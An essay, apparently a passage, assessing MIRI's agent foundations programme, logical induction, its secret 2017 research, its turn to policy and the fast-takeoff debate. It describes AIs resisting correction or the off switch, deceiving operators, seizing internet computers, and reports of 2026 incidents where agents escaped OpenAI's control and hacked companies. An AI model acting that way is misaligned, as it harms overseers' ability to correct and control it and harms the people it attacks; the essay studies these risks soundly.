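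A commenter in the dispute over the game suggested that funders should label their long shots before they know the results, and pay outsiders to review them. This would stop a funder from reclassifying failures as brave gambles afterwards. It also matters whose record is being reviewed. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have since decided to close it, and one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF* that its track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. A new team under the old name would have started with an unearned reputation. Research institutes' records call for the same caution, because an institute can keep its name for decades while its staff and plan change completely.

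### Questions for each bet

- What did the researchers assume about the world, about their leverage and about their own ability? Did they write it down at the time, with a date?
- What evidence for and against those assumptions could they have found then?
- What else could the same people have done with the same money?
- What did the work produce, and did anyone who builds AI use it?
- Has the future they planned for arrived, become unlikely or stayed open?
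- What would probably have happened without the work, and who disputes that?
- When the evidence changed, how quickly did they change course, and what could they salvage?
- Does the person giving the verdict have a bet of their own?

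## What did the agent foundations programme assume, and what did it produce?

Agent foundations is the mathematical programme that Dewey thought had about a 10% chance of mattering. It grew out of MIRI's decision in 2013 to concentrate on technical research. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a main report and six supporting papers. In 2016 MIRI retitled the report to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, and the programme took its name from the new title.

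### Why the theory had to come first

The programme's main report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), began from the claim that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A very capable AI with slightly wrong goals would therefore have an incentive to take resources from people, deceive its operators and resist repair. Programmers today fix a faulty system by switching it off and editing its code, but a superintelligent system might have acquired other hardware or rewritten its own software by the time they noticed the fault.

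Testing wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could never have found that trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A smarter system would have many more such tricks available outside the laboratory, so its developers would need to understand formally why it should behave well there.

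MIRI's model for this kind of understanding was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what the shortcuts in a practical chess program are supposed to approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent ideal for general intelligence. It could work on that ideal straight away and, once practical systems existed, explain why they came close to it.

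The programme did not depend on when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, because Soares and Fallenstein expected the theory to help whether it was ten years away or a hundred. They chose problems that seemed workable and neglected, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. For instance, an AI with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice to research AI deception, though it might do good work on computer vision.

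Most of this argument applies at any speed of takeoff, because wrong goals and misleading tests are a problem even if AI improves slowly. But the claim that theory had to come *first* is much stronger if takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, early systems might fail in small, survivable ways, and researchers could develop the theory by studying those failures. In 2016 Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote that progress would probably speed up near human level and leave little time to change research direction. The work on AI systems that design smarter successors also matters most if those successors arrive too quickly for people to examine each one.

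The programme also assumed that AI developers would use its theory. Soares described the AI designs that people could align as a small target in a huge space, and hoped that better theory would lead developers to build one of them. For that to happen, a principled design had to be able to compete with the alternatives, and developers had to choose it. By December 2026 the leading companies were still building neural networks whose inner workings nobody had designed. That would have been a problem for MIRI's plan even if everyone had known in 2014 that takeoff would be fast.

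### The plan to build a Friendly AI

MIRI had earlier also intended to build a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for an AI with reliably beneficial goals. According to Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory appears in MIRI's agenda, the plan around 2013 was for a small team, possibly with only one philosopher, to build one that would then improve itself. The plan assumed that a handful of people could solve alignment and also reach advanced AI before much larger groups did.

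Dai and Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations, disagree about how long this plan lasted. Dai has argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded MIRI's small-team plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan by then. In reply, Dai reported finding no clear retraction published by MIRI until much later. Dai also recalled hearing from Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards human-level AI.

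Dai conceded that the goal had changed by 2016, when MIRI was moving away from an AI that would act on humanity's idealised wishes and towards a limited one that could carry out a single decisive task. In Soares's public sketch from that year, a research community develops the theory and unnamed "AI-empowered projects" use limited systems to prevent disasters. Soares doesn't say there that MIRI would run such a project. Another participant in the argument pointed out that Yudkowsky has dated his despair about the whole situation to 2015, which fits badly with a confident plan to build AI.

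MIRI probably did still want to build something after 2013, but the evidence for 2016 is a recollection of a conversation, and it gives little indication of how large a part of MIRI's plans this was. Ngo also replied that the plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

### The main problems

One group of problems, which researchers now call embedded agency, arises because an AI is part of the world it reasons about. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is instead outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. A real AI runs on a machine that other things in the world can damage, copy or alter, and it has to fit its model of the world inside that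 machine.

AIXI also aims to maximise its reward signal, so it would do very well by seizing control of the signal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents with goals about the world itself, which raises another problem. Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of making diamonds, which they define as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the AI later adopts a theory of physics in which atoms are not basic, something has to determine what counts as a diamond in the new theory.

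In 2015 Soares set MIRI the goal of producing a fully embedded version of AIXI by 2020, which he called very ambitious. MIRI missed this target, one of the few in the programme's history that had a date.

Decision theory was another problem. Imagine that a program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
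| Program cooperates | $3 each | Program $0, copy $5 |
| Program defects | Program $5, copy $0 | $1 each |

Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed. Defecting then pays more whichever move the copy makes, so both programs defect and get $1. But the copy always makes the same move as the program, so the only possible results are $3 each and $1 each, and cooperating is better. Making this argument precise requires a theory of what would happen if a deterministic program did something it doesn't actually do. The theory also has to cover an opponent that matches the program only 98% of the time, or one that runs the same method in another programming language.

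The programme made some progress on cooperation. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, studied programs that read each other's code and act on what they can prove about each other. They found that some of these programs reliably cooperate with suitable opponents in a single round, and that no opponent can exploit them.

MIRI also studied how an AI could trust a successor smarter than itself. The AI can't check every action in advance, since that would require already knowing everything the successor would do. It has to reason in general terms, roughly that "my successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too." But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent mathematical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on such a system cannot prove that a successor using the same one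 will never go wrong. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle and had partial solutions in simplified settings.

The agenda's main answer to human error was corrigibility, meaning that an AI does not resist correction. If finishing a task is worth 10 points to an AI and being switched off is worth 0, the AI gains by blocking the off switch. If the programmers make being switched off worth 20, it gains by pressing the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the values so that the AI is indifferent to being switched off, but Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution.

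### Logical induction, step by step

The programme's best-known result concerns uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory rules this out, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A true mathematical statement follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so if the digit is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

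Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. The set-up has four parts:

- **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%.
- **Proofs.** A separate program slowly proves statements and adds them to a growing list.
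- **Traders.** A trader is a program that responds to the day's prices with orders to buy and sell. It has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- **Exploitation.** On any day, the statements proved so far leave open many ways in which the others could be true or false, and each gives the trader's holdings a possible value. The trader exploits the market if these values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed floor.

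A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* why this should produce good reasoning. The prices must come to reflect any pattern in mathematics that is easy to compute, because otherwise a trader could use the pattern to make money without limit.

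The proof that prices settle down is a good example. Suppose the price of some statement kept swinging for ever between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40 cents. Its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices don't allow any trader to make unlimited profits with limited risk, so they cannot swing like this.

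Similar arguments prove that the final prices obey the laws of probability. They also prove that a logical inductor can assign sensible prices to statements before the proof program settles them. If an efficient method can list a series of provable statements, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1, even if its proof comes much later. And if no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

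The proof that a logical inductor can exist starts with a single trader. A program looks for prices at which the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and so cannot profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders change smoothly with the price. The program finds a close approximation by trying one set of prices after another. The trader can then gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so its total gain never exceeds $1.

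The algorithm lists all the efficient traders and combines them into one. It gives each trader a budget, so that no trader's losses can cancel out the others' gains, and gives less weight to traders later in the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit, so no individual trader can exploit them either.

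Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more followed. The best argument that being hard to exploit captures something important is that this one simple condition leads to so many of the other properties.

Garrabrant and colleagues also wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use." The algorithm tries out prices by brute force against an ever-growing collection of traders. No one can calculate in general how long it will take to become confident of a provable statement, because a formula for the waiting time could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no computer program can do. The algorithm also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. The researchers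 hoped that the ideas would eventually inspire useful methods, much as Ray Solomonoff's earlier uncomputable theory of prediction had helped to inspire practical ways of combining many predictors.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy carried out the programme's most thorough outside review. MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with uncertainty about logical facts and one with systems that reason about themselves. The selection favoured newer staff because Open Philanthropy had asked for this, partly to find out what an extra researcher would add.

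The four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisors and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare views. The fifth item was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

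The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper on computer-checked proofs about a proof system, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Overall, the advisors' discussion suggested that the output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

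The advisors generally didn't think that solving the problems MIRI was studying would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, within 20 years. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had low potential but called this estimate particularly tentative. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because so few people were working on the problem and partly because MIRI had helped to define it.

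Three of the four advisors became leaders of competing approaches. Christiano developed prosaic alignment, Olah led work on mechanistic interpretability, and Amodei went on to run Anthropic. They had reasons to think their own directions were better, and they may have judged MIRI's by the standards of machine learning. But Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic of the four, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the result.

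Before the review, MIRI predicted that whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reception was weak evidence against the work. But the prediction also left a funder with very little basis for judging the work, because MIRI was claiming that even experts could not easily tell good work of this kind from bad.

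Soares later attributed much of the disagreement to MIRI's pessimism about machine learning. He doubted that anyone could align advanced AI without new techniques based on firmer theory. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that Open Philanthropy had left out a game theory paper, the only submission MIRI had written with academic publication in mind. A donor who knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford also thought the graduate-student comparison was unfair, and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented students he knew. He argued that the reviewers might have undervalued the work of turning vague problems into mathematical ones.

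The reception improved once people could read about logical induction. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2017 with $3.75 million over three years, citing a very positive review of the result by an outstanding machine learning researcher. A critic of MIRI lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that the next assessment would be no more favourable. The new review suggests that the first one underrated MIRI's technical ability, and that an expert could recognise good work without years of immersion. It changed the verdict on relevance much less. On balance, the advisors' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, though it was now more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

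Ten years later, the warning about deep learning looks right. The most capable systems use deep learning, and none of the companies building them has reported using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory to align a model. The 20-year forecast runs until 2036, so it is not yet formally settled.

### What other people took up

The programme's ideas have spread much further than its theorems. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with an important part in publicising and sharpening the problem of giving AI the right values, which MIRI had discussed in depth since 2001. Alignment researchers of all kinds now use the word "corrigibility", usually for a behaviour they hope to train into a model or test for. The agenda's mathematical question of what sort of reasoning would make an agent accept correction is still open.

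This influence is real, but much of it would have been possible without the mathematics. MIRI was already describing the problem of AI values more than a decade before it began full-time technical research. The credit belongs to MIRI's work as a whole, and only partly to its bet that a theory of ideal reasoning would be ready in time to guide AI developers.

The results can be good logic or philosophy even if they don't help anyone build a safe AI. Logical induction offers an answer to a difficulty that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950. A related 2013 paper by Christiano and others deals with how a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. Ngo reports that a logic professor thought it belonged in every logic textbook, though this is one person's opinion at second hand.

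Ngo makes the strongest case for continuing. Before Newton, motion also looked too messy for a short equation, and people could have said the same about life before Darwin. If a comparably simple theory of agents exists, it might apply to systems far beyond any that can be tested today, where methods tuned to current models may fail. Ngo also blames the programme's small size on funders who deferred to conventional researchers, which would mean that the theory was never properly tested.

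The comparison with Newton shows that surprising simplicity is possible, but not that it is likely here. Intelligence may be so complicated that every neat theory of it needs unrealistic assumptions. The complaint about funding is partly justified, since a small group's failure to finish in ten years is weak evidence that the job can't be done. The failure is stronger evidence against the original plan, which needed the theory to be ready before advanced AI was.

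Soares and Fallenstein also admitted that the theory they sought might make intelligent systems in general easier to design, but they expected it to help much more with aligned ones. Critics reply that a theory as powerful as Newton's would be useful to everyone building AI. Ngo has intuitions about why alignment would gain more, but has acknowledged a gap in the argument.

Some early contributors are less hopeful than the defenders. Dai sees the small-team plan as evidence that MIRI, like people in general, was bad at strategy and philosophy. The 2014 paper on cooperating programs credits another contributor with its main result. That contributor still finds the field's mathematics and philosophy extremely fun, but doesn't think the field has much connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now developing.

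## Why did MIRI's second research programme fail, and why did MIRI turn to policy?

In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme alongside agent foundations, partly because its senior staff had come to expect advanced AI sooner. They cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Within a few months, AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, without any large conceptual advance. MIRI's researchers now thought human-level AI by 2035 was moderately more likely, though they still thought it could easily take longer.

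### A replacement for gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which works out whether to raise or lower each number in the network to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted another way to build capable AI, one that people could understand and align from the start. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described this as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", where optimisation means searching for whatever best meets some goal.

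The second programme had a similar purpose to agent foundations. Soares called it deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At the age of ten, he had wondered what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 + infinity = infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too, but later ones worked out clear concepts that students can now learn. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "aiming" an AI at a goal.

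The new programme relied on software as well as theorems. Staff wrote programs, many in Haskell, a language that suits a mathematical style of programming, to test their intuitions. Good engineers could therefore contribute, whereas earlier work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. In December 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff within two years. It hired eight, with a ninth on the way.

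The bet had four main premises:

- **Someone could find the new foundations.** Soares was encouraged that separate lines of work kept turning out to be connected. He admitted that most outsiders would see no practical use in the research.
- **The foundations could compete with deep learning.** MIRI wanted methods that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, but it wasn't trying to match modern machine learning on efficiency or ease of use.
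- **There was time.** MIRI had to finish the work and pass it on before anyone built dangerous AI.
- **Secrecy would cost less than it saved.** MIRI kept most of the research private.

The second premise depended on the kind of AI developer that MIRI described in the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), a trustworthy, security-conscious project with a large enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety. This project would build an aligned AI with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger from other AI projects. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met these conditions.

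MIRI's haste also conflicted with the novelty of its approach. MIRI had itself pointed out in 2017 that if advanced AI came soon, it would probably have more in common with existing machine learning. So the evidence that made MIRI hurry was also evidence that developers would not adopt something completely different. Soares answered that a system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, even after major work on making it more reliable. Ignoring the possibility that advanced AI will resemble existing machine learning makes sense only if such AI really can't be aligned.

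### Research in private

By late 2018 MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it kept results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it saw a specific benefit to safety.

One reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's results would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory, and it could take years to find out. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

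He also thought secrecy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Secrecy would also save them the time spent explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. Recruitment and fundraising would be harder, and MIRI would get less criticism that it could use. He also acknowledged that the danger of helping AI developers mattered less if timelines were short, because new theory would have little time to influence their work. But he wasn't willing to adopt a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. MIRI was therefore hurrying because AI might arrive soon, while also taking a precaution that mattered most if AI arrived late. This was a defensible way to hedge, although the drawbacks were a heavy burden for a small group.

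The secrecy soon seemed to hurt MIRI's fundraising. Its 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), several donors disagreed with the secrecy or felt they had too little information to judge the work. MIRI listed other possible causes, including low cryptocurrency prices and changes to US tax law, and could not tell how much each had mattered. MIRI did not run out of money, because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave it about $5.3 million in 2020. Losing outside criticism may have done more harm, but that is much harder to measure.

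### The verdict in 2020

MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) described progress as "steady and significant" but much slower than MIRI wanted, partly because of ordinary software problems. In December 2019 Soares reported that he had expected more exciting results by then, but that he felt a little less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues might find that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked or arranged, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. He told donors that he expected exciting results "reasonably soon" (MIRI, 2019).

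A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares said he was uncertain whether it had failed because MIRI carried out the work badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong.

The cause of the failure matters to anyone who wants to try again. Better engineers could fix bad execution, and more years might be enough to solve a hard problem, but a flawed theory would not be worth either. MIRI could decide to stop without knowing the cause. Its leaders thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive, and trying to rescue it would take time away from finding a better plan. Some staff did try to rescue parts of the work, while others moved to new experiments or left.

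This verdict was on the programme from 2017, though people sometimes mistakenly cite it as proof that MIRI gave up on agent foundations in 2020. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also limited the cutback to the 2017 programme's research directions. MIRI's favourite public results of 2020 came from more theoretical work. They included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI didn't try to expand it.

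### What outsiders can score

Soares set out MIRI's arguments for secrecy in detail at the time, so outsiders can assess them. But MIRI withheld the technical details of the programme, so outsiders cannot check whether the early signs of progress justified the hope. Soares could not say which of his three causes was the real one, and outsiders cannot either. The failure is therefore only weak evidence about whether alternatives to gradient descent exist.

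Secrecy also made MIRI's research progress harder to judge. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish on agent foundations in 2018, using a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The results matched his prediction in two of five categories and fell short in three. But MIRI kept more of the year's research private than he had expected, so the scores are weak evidence of how much it learned. MIRI then stopped registering such predictions because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose.

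A few statements about the secret work can still be checked. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon, but MIRI's leaders gave up on it about two years later. In December 2019 he expected results "reasonably soon", but a year later the leaders had not regained hope in the work. Both statements look overconfident, although MIRI had warned donors in 2017 that most experiments don't work.

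I think MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure within four years, because an institute can keep a failed secret programme going for years without outsiders noticing. It is still hard to judge how much of the work is useful. Other researchers cannot build on private work and may unknowingly repeat its mistakes.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. Its leaders wrote up their views and argued with other researchers, and Yudkowsky announced "Death with Dignity". MIRI was ready to help fund any alignment idea that seemed even a little promising and wasn't already well funded. It would commit the whole institute only to a much more promising idea, and it found none.

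Events in 2023 gave MIRI's leaders more hope for politics than for research. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, which suggested that even less time was left. But the public also took the danger more seriously than they had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

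MIRI now put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments wouldn't do that yet, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

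Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, publicly disagreed with the new priorities. Thiergart thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more in the next few years than a campaign for substantial regulation.

The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) stated that MIRI's objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one commenter wondered how Garrabrant and other researchers would now make a living. Commenters also discussed the purpose of a pause. If it is meant to give people time to solve alignment, MIRI has a reason to keep funding alignment research, and it did still sponsor some.

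In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques remotely like current ones, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in The Decoder). The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI (2025) reported spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington. That November MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They proposed halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could continue without catastrophic risks.

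In 2026 MIRI holds that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary". It started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and in November it launched an advertising campaign. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone. A commenter replied that many viewers already distrust AI companies and know the idea.

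### The bet on a halt

MIRI's new strategy also bets on a particular kind of future. It assumes that governments can agree on a halt and enforce it in time, that MIRI can make this more likely, and that a research institute can learn to do political work well. Most of the strategy's value comes from futures where alignment would otherwise fail. If existing methods turn out to be good enough, a long halt would delay great benefits for little gain in safety. MIRI takes that downside seriously, since it thinks it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

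A halt had much more support in late 2026 than when MIRI changed course:

- In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- By September there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported.
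- World leaders at the United Nations called that month for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, but said that the urgency called for practical solutions.
- The United States and China began a dialogue on AI, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, covered for the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

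None of this is a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence has not become law, and the safety commitments that six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

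Government action looks less far-fetched than it did in 2023, but it is still untested whether governments will enforce a worldwide halt in time. Slower development would not meet MIRI's own standard, though a mechanism for pacing development might still provide part of the off switch that MIRI proposed as a fallback.

MIRI's own contribution is also uncertain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that a member of Congress held up the book in the chamber. It also describes AI agents escaping OpenAI's control and hacking other companies that summer, which would have alarmed many people even without the book. When someone asked under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) how outsiders could evaluate MIRI's future projects, a reply on MIRI's behalf conceded that its past work was little guide, because it meant to try things it had never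 done before. The best evidence the reply could offer was the book and its publicity, which show that MIRI can win attention outside its old field, but not how far that attention has moved any government.

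## Was the fast-takeoff premise wrong?

MIRI wanted to finish its theory early, and later wanted AI development halted, partly because its leaders expected few chances to correct mistakes once AI neared human level. Much of that expectation came from the idea of a fast takeoff, a phrase that covers several predictions. Events have gone against some of them, and others have not yet been properly tested.

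### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a scenario they called "foom". MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), along with a transcript of their second debate, in 2011.

Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement". Their AI would learn to reprogram itself, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition from the debate in which this process takes weeks or hours, and the resulting AI can do in a short time what would take people decades. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, adds that the typical version of the story involved very little computing power.

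Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves its tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps everything to itself until it can take over the world. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team used its own inventions, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, so an AI in a basement would have to outdo that whole community alone.

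Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the main point, which was that an AI could improve the intelligence that does the inventing, while Engelbart's tools did not improve their users' brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what Yudkowsky was predicting. Hanson thought he meant that an AI would go from unimportance to world domination in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might need years of work to reach the critical point, and that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was not unheard of. The forecast is hard to score when it could mean hours or two years, because researchers would have a much better chance to react in two years.

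In 2011 Hanson called the chance of a fast takeoff small but worth protecting against, and he was happy for Yudkowsky to work on it. His general advice, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is to wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, since resources saved until then can grow. He allows for exceptions but thinks someone has to argue for them.

### How much an AI gets back

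In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a question about returns. Suppose an AI uses one unit of improvement to improve itself further, and gets k more units back:

- If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never passes 2. Yudkowsky called this an intelligence fizzle.
- If k is slightly above 1, growth is exponential but fairly steady, like that of the world economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. It is still dramatic, since Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy double every month to every year.
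- If k is far above 1 and each round is short, the result is an explosion.

The length of a round matters as much as k. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

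Better software can help an AI improve itself further almost at once, while gains that depend on new chip factories take longer. An AI might also find much more hardware to use. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It takes over poorly secured computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it then works only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every improvement runs on all the new machines.

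Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, in which one project leaves everyone else behind. The 2013 paper lists conditions that would favour this, such as few leading projects, little publication, and AI designs so different that projects can't use each other's improvements. A global takeoff would be more likely if many projects used similar designs and often traded improvements.

### Christiano's case for a slower takeoff

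Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018 with his essay "Takeoff speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the essay's main forecast, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. People will therefore build the worse version first, and it will transform the world before the better one arrives. On this view, a slow takeoff brings large effects *sooner* than a fast one. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern of worse versions coming first.

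Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Small biological differences seem to have produced an enormous difference in ability, so an AI might be nearly useless until one last change makes it brilliant. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific work, whereas developers will try to make every AI useful, so the stage just before the brilliant one should already be valuable. Similarly, he expected self-improvement to be gradual, since weaker systems would also improve AI, only more slowly. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

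These arguments combine at least four claims, and each has its own consequences for research:

| Claim | What it implied for safety research |
|---|---|
| Weaker systems give no useful warning | Experiments on them teach little, so theory has to come first |
| One insight causes a sudden jump | Methods fitted to current designs could become useless overnight |
| One project gets far ahead | Only that project's safety work counts, and it might be a small team's |
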